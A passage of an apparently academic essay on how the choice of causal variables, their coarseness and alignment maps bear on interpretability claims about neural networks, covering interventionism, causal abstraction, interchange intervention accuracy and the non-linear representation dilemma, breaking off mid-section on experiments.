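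Ambiguous variables can also mislead researchers who never intervene. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show that standard methods for finding causal structure in data make mistakes when the variables are ill-defined. They suggest detecting such variables by representing the data in terms of statistically independent components. Independence would not favour either pair in the two-neuron network, because the variables in each pair depend on each other. H1 and H2 are never active together, and S is always the absolute value of D.

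### Whether the means matter

Epidemiologists have argued about a similar problem. In 2008, Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman questioned whether "the effect of obesity on mortality" was well defined. People can lose weight through diet or exercise, and the two may affect survival differently even if they lead to the same weight. Hernán and Taubman recommended studying behaviours that people can change. The statistician Paul Holland had earlier taken the stricter view that only things that could be treatments in an experiment can be causes, which excludes attributes such as race and sex.

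In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) rejects both positions. He considers a variable a cause if other variables respond to it, whether or not anyone can manipulate it. Sex is a cause because hormone levels and height depend on it. The expression do(obesity = x) refers to a hypothetical minimal intervention that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact. It doesn't involve diet or exercise, so their side effects don't count as effects of obesity.

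Pearl's best example is tyre pressure. We can change it only by changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, each of which has other effects. Pressure still has a definite effect on how bumpy a ride is, and knowing that effect helps us predict the result of any method of changing the pressure. Similarly, researchers want to know what smoking does to the lungs even if a government can only regulate advertising.

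The example works because the bumpiness depends on the pressure and not on how the pressure came about. Y depends on S in the same way, so do(S = 4) has a definite effect on Y. But Z also depends on how S reaches 4, and asking for a minimal intervention doesn't determine the effect on Z unless we also specify what stays fixed. An instruction like "paint the wall red or blue" is only partly specified, and Pearl says it yields a range of values unless one adds further assumptions. "Set S to 4" is also only partly specified when the model contains the neurons but not D.

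Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, separates the question of whether X has a definite effect on Y under ideal interventions from the question of whether the available intervention lets researchers find out what that effect is. The obesity debate tends to merge the two. Dong calls an intervention well defined if the answer to both is yes, and always with respect to a particular effect. Inconsistent results can therefore have different causes and need different remedies.

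Total cholesterol fails on the first question, so it should be replaced with LDL and HDL. Dong points out that holding LDL fixed doesn't solve the problem, because an intervention on the total that keeps LDL constant is an intervention on HDL. Likewise, setting S in the network while H1 stays fixed is just setting H2. Obesity may fail only on the second question. If diet and exercise also affect mortality by routes that bypass obesity, researchers can try to measure those side effects and subtract them. Whether fat tissue itself has a consistent effect on health is a physiological question, and Dong finds nothing in Hernán and Taubman's argument that shows it does not.

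Dong describes another kind of failure, closer to the difficulties with "refusal" in a language model. People disagree about what race is, including whether it is biological, social or a matter of ancestry. An ideal intervention on race would change different things on each account, so more data would not settle its effect. Dong thinks Pearl is too relaxed about such cases. Researchers who disagree about which activations make up refusal are in much the same position, although each proposal corresponds to an edit that anyone can repeat exactly.

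### Causes relative to a set of variables

If the choice of variables determines which interventions there are, it may also determine what causes what. Woodward's 2003 definition makes this dependence explicit. X is a direct cause of Y relative to a set of variables if some intervention on X would change Y while further interventions hold all the other variables in the set fixed. Critics objected that this makes causation depend on how we choose to represent the world.

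Woodward replied in 2008 that only direct causation is relative to the choice of variables. On his view, X is a cause of Y without qualification if a model using at least one set of variables, known or unknown, would correctly represent it as a cause. A causal relation can therefore exist even if a model with poorly chosen variables doesn't show it.

This reply runs into trouble in a system with two equations, R = P and Q = P − R. Changing P alone never changes Q, because P's direct effect on Q and its effect through R cancel. Changing P while holding R fixed does change Q, so P is a cause of Q in Woodward's unqualified sense. But someone who knows only that P causes Q, and has never heard of R, doesn't know how to change Q. Interventionism was supposed to connect causal knowledge to knowledge of how to change things, and the unqualified notion weakens that connection. This is a reason to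 accept that causation is relative to a set of variables.

The two-neuron network gives another reason. Whether S causes Z depends on which variable accompanies it:

- With D, Z = D, and S has no effect on Z.
- With H1, Z = 2H1 − S, and raising S lowers Z.
- With H2, Z = S − 2H2, and raising S raises Z.

All three equations are true of the network. Since S influences Z in at least one set of variables, S is a cause of Z without qualification. But every direction in the layer can be paired with another variable so that it influences Z. All of them are therefore causes of Z in this sense, and the claim that a particular direction causes Z is almost uninformative. S and H1 overlap in the neuron description, which could be seen as making them a bad pair, but they can take any two values independently of each other, just as H1 and H2 can.

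Causal claims can be relative to a choice of variables and still be objective. "S has no effect on Z while D stays fixed" is true whichever variables a researcher prefers, and anyone can check it by running the network. The claim becomes disputable only when a researcher leaves out "while D stays fixed".

### Criteria for good variables

Even if no set of variables is uniquely correct, some may be better than others. Woodward treats this as a question about means and ends: given that the aim is causal explanation, which variables serve it best? Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists seven of Woodward's criteria, which in slightly shortened form are:

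1. It is clear what would happen if someone set the variable.
2. Setting it has unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest.
3. One can set it independently of the values of the other variables.
4. The variables satisfy the causal Markov condition.
5. The relations between them are as close to deterministic as possible.
6. Those relations remain stable when background conditions change.
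7. The resulting graph represents the causal dependencies accurately.

Woodward also values sparse models, which have relatively few causal relations. (A further requirement, proportionality, concerns how much detail a cause should include, which is a matter of coarseness.) These criteria are much stricter than the two-value minimum that Franklin-Hall criticises.

A causal model of a neural network can use at least four kinds of variables: neurons, rotated directions, whole layers, and features from a sparse autoencoder, which many researchers use. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a list. The list usually contains many more directions than the layer has neurons.

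| Criterion | Neurons | A full set of rotated directions | Learned sparse features | Whole layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear and unambiguous to set (1, 2) | Yes | Yes, but a single direction may not be | Only with a rule for the other features and the error | Yes |
| Independent of each other (3) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Markov condition, determinism (4, 5) | Yes | Yes | Approximately | Yes |
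| Stable relations (6) | Depends on the effect | Depends on the effect | Hoped for, needs testing | Yes |
| Accurate graph (7) | Yes | Yes | Approximately | Yes, but with little detail |
| Sparse relations | Often not | For well-chosen directions | Few active at once, but their effects may spread | Yes |

Neurons and rotated directions do equally well on the first five criteria, because any translation of a deterministic layer into other variables is also deterministic and complete. The Markov condition holds as long as the model includes the input, which accounts for the correlations within the layer.

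Learned features fail the third criterion because there are more of them than there are neurons. Suppose that an autoencoder describes the two neurons with three features, one for H1, one for H2 and one for both rising together. Both neurons being at 2 could then mean that the first two features are at 2, or that the third alone is. Turning on the third feature is the same edit as turning on the other two, so a researcher can't credit the result to one feature without using the autoencoder's rule for choosing between descriptions. Two autoencoders with different rules could attribute the same edit to different features.

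A whole layer, taken as a single variable, does well on almost everything, and it avoids the choice between neurons and directions because every translation describes the same layer. But the model can then represent only that the layer causes Y and Z. It can't represent that Y depends on S but not on D.

Effects are sometimes more stable in one description than in the other, but which one depends on the later neuron being affected. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(S − 3). Raising H1 from 0 to 2 doesn't change the neuron's output if H2 is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 if H2 is 2. The effect of H1 therefore varies with H2, while the effect of S doesn't vary with D. If the later neuron computes ReLU(H1 − 3) instead, the effect of S varies with D, while the effect of H1 doesn't vary with H2.

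The neurons and the directions S and D are equally sparse, with six arrows each, if we count the arrows into the layer as well as those out of it. Each neuron applies ReLU to its own weighted sum of the inputs. If we include these two sums as variables, the neurons have two arrows in, one from each sum, and four arrows to the outputs. S and D each depend on both sums, so they have four arrows in and two to the outputs. The neurons therefore give a simpler description of how the network computes the layer, while S and D are simpler for describing how it uses the layer afterwards.

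Rice objects that Woodward's criteria for choosing variables help only scientists who want causal explanations. In practice, Rice argues, the choice depends first on which measurements, data and mathematical methods are available, which Rice calls the "tyranny of availability". We should then be slow to conclude that the variables of a successful model are the natural ones, since they may only be the best of those that scientists could use. This applies to interpretability research, where directions and sparse features are popular partly because linear algebra makes them easy to find and edit.

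### When software can set every variable

In most sciences, practical limits on manipulation rule out many strange variables. Spirtes considers an argument of this kind for the two particles. The particles are in separate regions of space, and changing K without changing L requires moving both at once, each by an amount that depends on where the other is. No mechanism could do that reliably, because a signal would have to travel between them faster than light. So the positions look like the right variables, rather than K and L.

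Spirtes accepts the intuition but doubts that it helps in the sciences that need help choosing variables. Passing a law or giving a drug is a complex action, and nobody knows beforehand which variable it manipulates. One drug might lower LDL, and another might lower total cholesterol while leaving the difference between LDL and HDL unchanged. Intelligence and personality, or inflation and national income, don't occupy separate regions of space either. Still, only certain drugs and policies are available, which gives researchers some reason to prefer certain variables.

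This reason does not apply to a neural network. To set S to 4 while D stays fixed, a program pauses after the hidden layer, computes D from the two neurons, stores (4 + D)/2 in the first and (4 − D)/2 in the second, and continues. This takes a line or two more code than setting H1. The same method works for any direction in a layer of any size, as long as the researcher specifies the remaining coordinates. The dispute between Holland and Pearl over non-manipulable causes hardly arises here, since every direction is a possible treatment even under Holland's strict test. Researchers therefore cannot use the test to choose among directions. Nor can they choose by checking whether an edit changes something, because an edit along almost any direction will.

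A programmer could rewrite the two-neuron network to store S and D, adjust the weights in the next step, and get the same outputs. The fact that the computer currently stores the neurons and not D is therefore a weak reason to prefer neurons. ReLU is a better reason, since it acts on each neuron separately and would not have the same effect if it acted on S and D. But this reason doesn't apply to a transformer's residual stream, the shared vector to which the layers add their results. Later layers take weighted sums of its coordinates, and no function like ReLU acts on the coordinates one at a time, so there is much less reason to treat them as special.

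The remaining reasons for preferring one set of variables concern a particular effect, such as whether a direction influences it in the same way on many inputs, or whether the later layers depend on that direction and not on the others. Experiments can test these, and in the two-neuron network they would favour S for explaining Y, D for explaining Z, and H1 for explaining the output W = H1 from the previous section. The suitable variables for the same layer therefore depend on the output being explained, even when only linear translations are allowed.

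## How coarse the variables should be

S and D describe the hidden layer in as much detail as the neurons do. A researcher can also describe it in less detail, for example by recording only whether S is above 0. Leaving out detail often seems to improve an explanation, and philosophers have tried to say why.

A standard example comes from Stephen Yablo. A pigeon has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red. Someone shows it a scarlet target, and it pecks. "Because the target was red" seems a better explanation than "because the target was scarlet", since the exact shade of red made no difference. Interventionism counts both properties as causes, so it needs a further principle to rank them.

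### Proportionality and its difficulties

Woodward's principle of proportionality says that a good explanation cites a cause just specific enough for its effect. First, the description of the cause should give accurate information about when each alternative state of the effect would occur. Second, it should give only that information, so that the cause has no alternative values that leave the effect unchanged. Franklin-Hall reads these conditions together as requiring a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and the values of the effect, and argues that this does not pick out the right level of specificity.

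As written, the principle does not determine which level of detail to use, because whether "scarlet" passes depends on what we contrast it with. If the alternative is "any other colour", "scarlet" fails, because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. But it passes if the variable's only values are "scarlet" and "cyan", because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. A variable with the values "red" and "non-red" passes equally well. We can always construct a variable that passes by pairing the exact circumstances of the event, in as much detail as we like, with equally detailed circumstances in which it would not have happened.

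A natural repair is to require exhaustivity, but this can favour causes so broad that they explain hardly anything. Exhaustivity means that the values of the cause should cover all the circumstances that could produce the effect or its absence. Red then beats scarlet, because the scarlet–cyan variable leaves out every other colour. But the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. "Red target or food or tickling or stimulation", contrasted with "none of these", is therefore more exhaustive than red and still matches pecking one-to-one. By the same standard, an ecologist should explain a fall in the number of rabbits by "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit flu, or an earthquake" rather than by an increase in foxes.

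The third step concerns stability. A causal relation is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions. A red target makes the pigeon peck only if there is light and the nerves from the eye are intact, whereas food has other requirements. The long disjunction needs all these conditions together, so it is less stable than red alone. Franklin-Hall argues that balancing stability against exhaustivity still won't lead us to a sensible middle level, because we can write the conditions into the variable: "red target and light and intact nerves, or food and whatever food requires, or ...". This variable is proportional, exhaustive and as stable as a law of physics.

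Franklin-Hall blames the rule that anything with two values can be a variable, and considers two ways to tighten it. One is to allow only metaphysically "natural" properties, which fits poorly with a theory meant to avoid metaphysics. The other, from the philosopher John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can currently manipulate. That would make the right level of explanation depend on the available tools. It also could not help with neural networks, because software can set every variable in them.

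Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends interventionism by appealing to its view that the purpose of explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. "Red rather than non-red" provides all the information that "scarlet rather than cyan" does, and more. But the long disjunction omits the information that changing the colour alone would have prevented the pecking, which "red" provides. An intervention on the disjunction also has to control whether anyone feeds or tickles the pigeon.

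Blanchard therefore limits exhaustivity to alternatives that exclude one another. Covering more shades of red counts as a gain because a target cannot be both scarlet and crimson, but adding tickling does not, because the target can be red while someone tickles the pigeon. This limited principle does not rank red against the disjunction that includes tickling, so Blanchard uses a second principle, specificity, to choose between them. Specificity favours red, since citing the disjunction suggests that preventing a tickle might have prevented the pecking, which is false in this case because nobody tickled the pigeon. Blanchard also reports a compatible reply from Woodward. If colour, tickling and food have separate variables, a causal graph can show that blindfolding the pigeon would block one route to pecking and leave the others open, which a graph with a single combined variable cannot show.

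The reply works for the pigeon, but it assumes we already know which features of the situation are separate. Suppose we want to explain why Y was above 0 in the two-neuron network on the input (3, 1). If the neurons are the basic variables, "S was above 0" means "H1 or H2 was above 0", which combines two things that someone could set independently. Only H1 made a difference on this input, so by Blanchard's specificity principle "H1 was above 0" is the better explanation. If S and D are the basic variables instead, S is a single feature like colour, and "S was above 0" is at the right level. Blanchard's principles can rank coarse and fine causes once we have chosen the basic variables, but Franklin-Hall's complaint was about how we choose them.

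### Matching a network to a simpler model

Interpretability researchers usually propose a level of detail by writing down a simple algorithm, then look for its variables in the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". To test the result, researchers need a definition of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one.

Let L be the detailed model and H, without a number, the simpler one. Run(L) stands for the values that all of L's variables take, and L_i for the model L under the intervention i. Geiger, Harding and Icard call H an exact transformation of L if there is a map τ from states of L to states of H, and a map ω from interventions on L to interventions on H, such that

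τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, we can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the simpler model. Both routes have to give the same answer. The two maps must also reach every state and every intervention of H that we consider.

Constructive abstraction is a special case in which H is simpler because it leaves out distinctions. Each variable of H corresponds to a group of variables in L, and its value depends only on that group. The groups do not overlap, and some variables of L may belong to none. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that we can build any such correspondence from three operations: leaving out variables, merging variables, and merging values of a variable. They connect merging values with proportionality, since going from shades of red to "red" merges values.

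One of their own examples shows how a merger can go wrong. They start with the network that has H1, H2 and a third neuron for x1 + x2. Half the sum of the three activations is the larger input. They leave out the third neuron, merge H1 and H2 into one variable, and then merge that variable's values into two, "the first input is larger" and "the second input is larger". The resulting model correctly outputs x1 in the first case and x2 in the second for every input.

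Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present this final model as an abstraction of the network, but it does not satisfy their definition. If the base is (3, 1) and we copy both H1 and H2 from the source (6, 2), the final model predicts that the output will stay at 3, because the first input is larger in both pairs. The network gives (4 + 0 + 4)/2 = 4. Setting the merged variable to "the first input is larger" is an ambiguous manipulation, because H1 can then be 2 or 4 and the two values have different effects. A model that kept S, the size of the difference, would satisfy the definition. The final model matches the network on every ordinary run, so only an intervention could reveal the mistake.

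### A network that compares two pairs

Psychologists test abstract reasoning by showing a child or an animal two pairs of objects and asking whether both pairs stand in the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, B1 and B2, and one output, C:

- B1: is the first pair equal?
- B2: is the second pair equal?
- C: do B1 and B2 have the same value?

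Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network for this task, with four inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its first layer consists of two copies of the two-neuron network. H1 and H2 compare x1 with x2 as before, while H3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and H4 = ReLU(x4 − x3). S is again the absolute difference within the first pair, and T = H3 + H4 is the same for the second. The second layer has four neurons, with the values ReLU(S − T), ReLU(T − S), S and T. The output neuron weights them by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 and applies ReLU again, so the output is

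R = ReLU(|S − T| − 0.99(S + T)).

The answer is "same relation" if R is 0 and "different relation" if R is above 0.

| First pair | Second pair | S | T | R | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | Same relation |
| Equal | Unequal | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | Different relation |
| Unequal | Equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | Different relation |
| Unequal | Unequal | 1 | 1 | 0 | Same relation |

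For inputs of 0 and 1, |S − T| alone would be enough. The subtraction helps when the differences vary in size. For example, the pairs (3, 1) and (5, 1) give S = 2 and T = 4, and R is still 0, as it should be. The network gives the wrong answer only if both pairs are unequal and one difference is more than 199 times the other. With weights of exactly −1, the network would fail because R would always be 0.

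The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of this network. B1 corresponds to the group H1 and H2, and its value is "equal" if the two neurons have the same activation. B2 corresponds to H3 and H4 in the same way, C corresponds to R, and the second layer belongs to no group. In the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair is equal and the second is not. R is 0.01, so the network's answer is "different relation". Copying the values of H1 and H2 from the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), whose first pair is unequal, raises S to 1 and lowers R to 0, so the answer becomes "same relation". Setting B1 to "unequal" in the algorithm has the same effect.

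The 16 inputs give 256 combinations of base and source for testing B1. The test succeeds for all of them, because the first pair affects R only through S, which is 0 for equal pairs and 1 for unequal ones. If H1 and H2 were both set to 1 by hand, the map would assign B1 the value "equal", but S would be 2 and the network would treat the pair as unequal. This doesn't count against the abstraction as Geiger, Harding and Icard define it, since they consider only values that arise from the network's inputs, and no input activates both neurons.

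### When the neurons have to be rotated first

Trained networks are rarely this tidy, as a second small example shows. Its network computes "x1 and x2" for inputs of 0 and 1, using two neurons:

- G1 = x1 cos 20° − x2 sin 20°
- G2 = x1 sin 20° + x2 cos 20°

The answer is "true" if G1 + G2 is above 1.8, which happens only on the input (1, 1). Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, ask whether G1 stores the first input and G2 the second. If so, copying G1 from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should make the answer true. But G1 becomes 0.60 and G2 stays at 0.94, so their sum is 1.54 and the answer stays false. With (1, 0) as the source, G1 becomes 0.94 and the answer becomes true. The effect of copying G1 therefore depends on the source's second input, which G1 was not supposed to store.

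Rotating the layer back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that equal x1 and x2 exactly, and every swap of these coordinates works. The algorithm is therefore an abstraction of the translated network, though not under the original pairing of variables with neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this relation abstraction-under-translation, because one first translates the detailed model into other variables and then groups and merges those. They propose it as the definition of implementing an algorithm.

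Geiger, Wu and colleagues find suitable rotations with a method called distributed alignment search. It rotates a layer's activations on the base and the source, replaces some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, rotates the result back and completes the run. If P is the projection onto the chosen directions, I is the identity and h is the vector of activations, the edited activations are

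h_new = P h_source + (I − P) h_base.

Gradient descent, the procedure used to train the network, adjusts the rotation until the outputs match the simple model's predictions as often as possible.

Geiger, Harding and Icard trained a feed-forward network on the comparison task, known as hierarchical equality, until the network solved it perfectly. They report that no grouping of its neurons made the two-step algorithm an abstraction of the network. Rotating a hidden layer did, and 100% of the interchange interventions then gave the predicted answer. The network's representations of the two comparisons could not be broken down into representations of the individual objects, so the network had computed the relations rather than just carrying the objects forward.

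A second experiment also gave 100%. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in one word. At one place in the model, a swap changed the answer just as it should for a variable representing "the first word implies the second", as "dog" implies "mammal". But that variable could be broken down into one representation for each word, so the swaps had moved the relation by moving both words. The perfect score for the coarse variable did not reveal this finer structure.

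It is also unclear which translations should count. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that computes the final answer in one step from all four inputs. The circuit also compares the first pair but doesn't use the result. A reversible translation turns it into the two-step algorithm, although setting B1 then means changing the original circuit's rule for computing its final answer. They accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, and add that an implementation claim can be true without explaining much. Rotations are a much narrower class than reversible translations. Without any limits on translations, the notion of implementation could become trivial.

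### What a score of 90% supports

Few trained networks match a simple algorithm exactly, so approximate abstraction measures how closely the two sides of the equation agree. This requires a measure of distance between results, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic that combines the distances into one number.

How accurate a coarse model appears depends heavily on the statistic used to measure its error. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues compare ordinary addition with a model that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 27 and 35, the true sum of 62 rounds down to 60, but the model gives 20 + 30 = 50. If all final digits are equally likely, this error of 10 occurs in 45% of cases, so the average error is 4.5, the largest error is 10, and the model is correct in 55% of cases.

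Interchange intervention accuracy, a statistic of the last kind, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output is what the simpler model predicts. Even a useless variable can score well. Suppose that someone aligns B1 with a neuron whose value the rest of the network doesn't use. Swapping that value never changes the network's answer, so the answer matches the prediction whenever the simpler model predicts no change. For the small comparison network, the simpler model predicts no change in half of the 256 combinations, so the neuron scores 50%. If the researcher had chosen inputs so that only a tenth of the swaps should change the answer, the same neuron would score 90%. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the swaps should have changed the answer.

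An average can also hide a pattern in the failures. Suppose someone aligns B1 with H1 alone, which is half of the correct group. The score is 176 out of 256, or 69%. If the source's first pair is (1, 0), every swap succeeds. If it is (0, 1), only a quarter succeed, because H1 is 0 for that pair, just as it is for equal pairs. A researcher could tell from these failures that H2 is missing, but not from the 69% alone.

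The same problem arises in larger networks. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Swaps showed that the network still held the three numbers separately up to layer 4. By layer 11, they could find only the complete sum. Between those layers, several hypotheses were partly accurate, and the best of those about partial sums was that the network had added the first two numbers. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an analysis that succeeds on 70% of swaps is mostly right or could be entirely misleading.

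Pîslar and colleagues' solution is to let different inputs follow different algorithms. In a combined model, the network might add the first two numbers on some inputs and still keep them separate on others. They assign any input that fits no algorithm to a trivial model, which specifies only that the network arrives at the correct total. This model is perfectly accurate at every layer but doesn't describe any of the steps. They therefore report both the accuracy of the swaps and the "strength" of the hypothesis, which is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model.

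On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, a single algorithm could cover at most half of the inputs at a required accuracy of 100%, while two of the combined models covered 75% and 88%. At a required accuracy of 80%, every model, single or combined, covered all the inputs. A threshold of 80% therefore could not distinguish between the rival hypotheses, but thresholds of 90% and above could.

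Some of the advantage of combined models is built into the method. The procedure starts with the single algorithm that covers the most inputs, then adds others for the remaining inputs, so it cannot cover fewer inputs than that algorithm alone. It also groups the inputs after seeing which swaps succeeded, and requires accuracy only for swaps within a group. The size of the improvement is still informative, but it would be more convincing if the groups followed a rule stated in advance, such as separating small numbers from large ones.

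One could instead reach 100% by building the network's errors into the simpler model. Suppose a network follows the two-step algorithm but treats one unequal pair as equal. An algorithm with that exception built in would match the network perfectly. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the original algorithm, though less accurate, may still be the better explanation. It lets us say that the network gave the wrong answer because it misrepresented the pair. Judged by the algorithm with the exception, the network made no error.

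Even perfect interchange intervention accuracy is limited evidence that a network implements a particular algorithm. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that this measure compares only outputs. It uses the simpler model to predict an answer but doesn't test that model's variables, equations or graph. Their own method therefore doesn't specify an algorithm for the network. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher lists the possible answers and sets the rule that a swap should transfer the position of the source's answer. If the base's options are X, C, P and A, and the source's answer is in fourth place, the patched network should answer A.

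On a standard benchmark, this worked about as well as a search guided by a complete algorithm, given the same data and training. Because researchers can get such scores without writing an algorithm, the score for one variable cannot show which algorithm the network follows. A model with several intermediate variables is easier to refute, because each variable must occupy its own part of the network and swapping several at once must also work.

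From a score of 90%, we can predict that about nine in ten further swaps of the same kind will give the expected output. This doesn't mean that the network follows the algorithm on 90% of inputs, because every swap involves two inputs. The failures could come from a few inputs whose swaps nearly always fail, or they could be spread across all inputs.

### Testing a level and choosing one

Causal abstraction does not provide the constraint on variables that Franklin-Hall asked for, because its definition allows a near-vacuous cause as well as "red". Suppose a model has separate variables for colour, food and tickling, any of which can make the pigeon peck. We can group the three into one variable and merge its values into "at least one of these" and "none of these". The result is a constructive abstraction, and its interchange intervention accuracy would be 100%.

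The definition enforces the first half of proportionality, because a merger fails if the merged values have different effects. This rules out merging scarlet with cyan, and it is why "the first input is larger" failed. But the definition does not penalise a model for keeping distinctions that make no difference, or for having groups so large that the model explains very little.

The definition also makes Blanchard's objection to the long disjunction precise. The map ω covers only interventions that set a whole group. "Change the colour and leave everything else alone" sets part of a group, so no intervention on the lumped variable corresponds to it. The lumped model therefore makes no predictions about changing only the colour.

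In the small comparison network, at least four models pass every test:

- the network itself, with all 13 of its variables
- a model whose intermediate variables are the signed differences, x1 − x2 and x3 − x4
- the two-step algorithm, with "equal" and "unequal"
- a model with no intermediate variables, which goes straight from the inputs to the answer

The strength measure of Pîslar and colleagues gives no credit to the model without intermediate variables. It doesn't rank the other three, since it measures how many inputs a model covers, not how much the model reveals about them.

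Geiger, Harding and Icard choose the level according to the purpose of the explanation, which for them is often to predict what a system will do in new situations. Franklin-Hall doubted pragmatic answers of this general kind, but this one makes the right level depend on the question rather than on the tools available. If we only want to know why the network answered "same relation", the sign of x1 − x2 is as irrelevant as the exact shade of red. If someone adds an output that shows which input of the first pair is larger, the two-step algorithm can no longer predict everything the network does, but the model with signed differences can.

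## When any algorithm can be found in any network

The simple alignment maps in the examples so far only grouped neurons or rotated a layer. Causal abstraction also allows complex ones, and without some limit on the maps, its tests become too easy to pass. Philosophers faced the same problem decades ago when they asked what makes a physical object a computer.

### Computation in a rock

On an early account, an object implements a computation if we can map its physical states to the computation's states so that the physical changes follow the computation's steps. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) objected that almost any object would then implement almost any computation. For example, a traffic light's program goes from green to amber to red and back to green. A rock warming in the morning sun has a slightly different temperature every minute. If we map its first temperature to green,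 its second to amber, its third to red, its fourth to green again, and so on, the rock implements the program on this account.

David Chalmers answered that causal and counterfactual structure has to match too. The rock's mapping covers only what happened that morning, whereas a real controller would turn red next whenever someone switched it to amber. Chalmers also required a computation's state to have several components, each realised in its own part of the object, with the parts influencing one another as the components do. Geiger, Harding and Icard, who recount this debate, treat causal abstraction as a precise version of that requirement.

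If Chalmers's answer is enough, interchange interventions should distinguish a network that runs an algorithm from one that only gives the same outputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that these interventions cannot do this if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex.

### The theorem and its five assumptions

The theorem allows any reversible translation of each layer and considers only swaps of values that inputs can produce. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The assumptions, in plain words, are:

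1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of arbitrary real numbers.
2. Different inputs have different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. Every possible answer is reachable from every layer, meaning that some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer.
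4. The algorithm fits into the network. The layers come in a suitable order for its steps, with one neuron for each variable and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm on all ordinary runs.

The two-neuron network violates the second assumption, because the inputs (3, 1) and (4, 2) both give H1 = 2 and H2 = 0. One possible algorithm stores the first input and then computes its distance from the second. If the base is (0, 0), copying the stored value from (3, 1) should give Y = 3, and copying it from (4, 2) should give Y = 4. The hidden layer is identical for the two sources, so no map can satisfy both predictions. For positive inputs, a third neuron that computes x1 + x2 would remove this obstacle, since the three activations would determine both inputs.

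Larger networks seem to satisfy the assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights does so with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. In each of ten repetitions, they checked 1.28 million inputs to their small trained networks and found no two with the same activations. Training did push inputs with the same answer together, leaving only very small differences to tell them apart. The closest pair with the same answer was about twice as close as the closest pair with different answers in the input, and about 270 times as close in the last hidden layer.

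The fifth assumption, that the network does the task, is easy to overlook. The paper's abstract states that "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm", under reasonable assumptions, and then describes successful maps for networks that cannot do the task. But the proof requires this assumption, and Geiger, Harding and Icard also list it among the theorem's conditions. It is needed because leaving the network alone counts as one of the interventions. If the network gives a wrong answer on an ordinary run, no alignment map can correct it, because the map only has an effect when someone swaps something. The theorem therefore implies that we can find every way of adding numbers in a network that adds them, but not that the network also plays chess.

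### How to build a map that fits

The small network that computes "x1 and x2" satisfies all five assumptions. Its two neurons, G1 and G2, are a rotated version of the inputs, and it answers "true" if G1 + G2 is above 1.8. We can make it pass every test for an algorithm it has no apparent connection with:

- V: are the two inputs equal?
- Answer: V and x1

This computes "x1 and x2" correctly but in a roundabout way. To find V in the network, we give each input a code number and describe the hidden layer with two new coordinates that both equal the input's code on ordinary runs.

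| Input | V | New coordinates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | Yes | 10, 10 |
| (0, 1) | No | 20, 20 |
| (1, 0) | No | 30, 30 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 40, 40 |

The first coordinate stands for V, with 10 and 40 meaning "yes" and 20 and 30 meaning "no". Suppose the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 0). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives the pair (10, 30). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it corresponds to. The algorithm predicts "true", because V is now "yes" and x1 is still 1. We therefore assign the pair to activations that make the network answer "true", such as G1 = 1 and G2 = 1.

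There are 12 such mixed pairs. The algorithm predicts "true" for three of them and "false" for nine, and we assign each pair its own unused activations for which the network gives the predicted answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is then 100%. Each mixed pair identifies both the base and the source, which together determine the algorithm's prediction, so the map can serve as a lookup table for those predictions. The network only has to answer "true" for some activations and "false" for others.

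The general proof works the same way, layer by layer. It treats activations as real numbers, so there are always unused values. The method also resembles the one for the rock, which is never in the same state twice, so we can label each state as we please. Chalmers's requirement adds many counterfactual cases that the labels must get right, but a sufficiently flexible map can accommodate those too.

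### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

A map might exist but be impossible to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one, using three kinds of map. The simplest used groups of neurons, the second allowed rotations and other linear maps that preserve distances, and the third was a reversible neural network, one whose output always determines its input. They trained the maps on some swaps and measured their accuracy on others.

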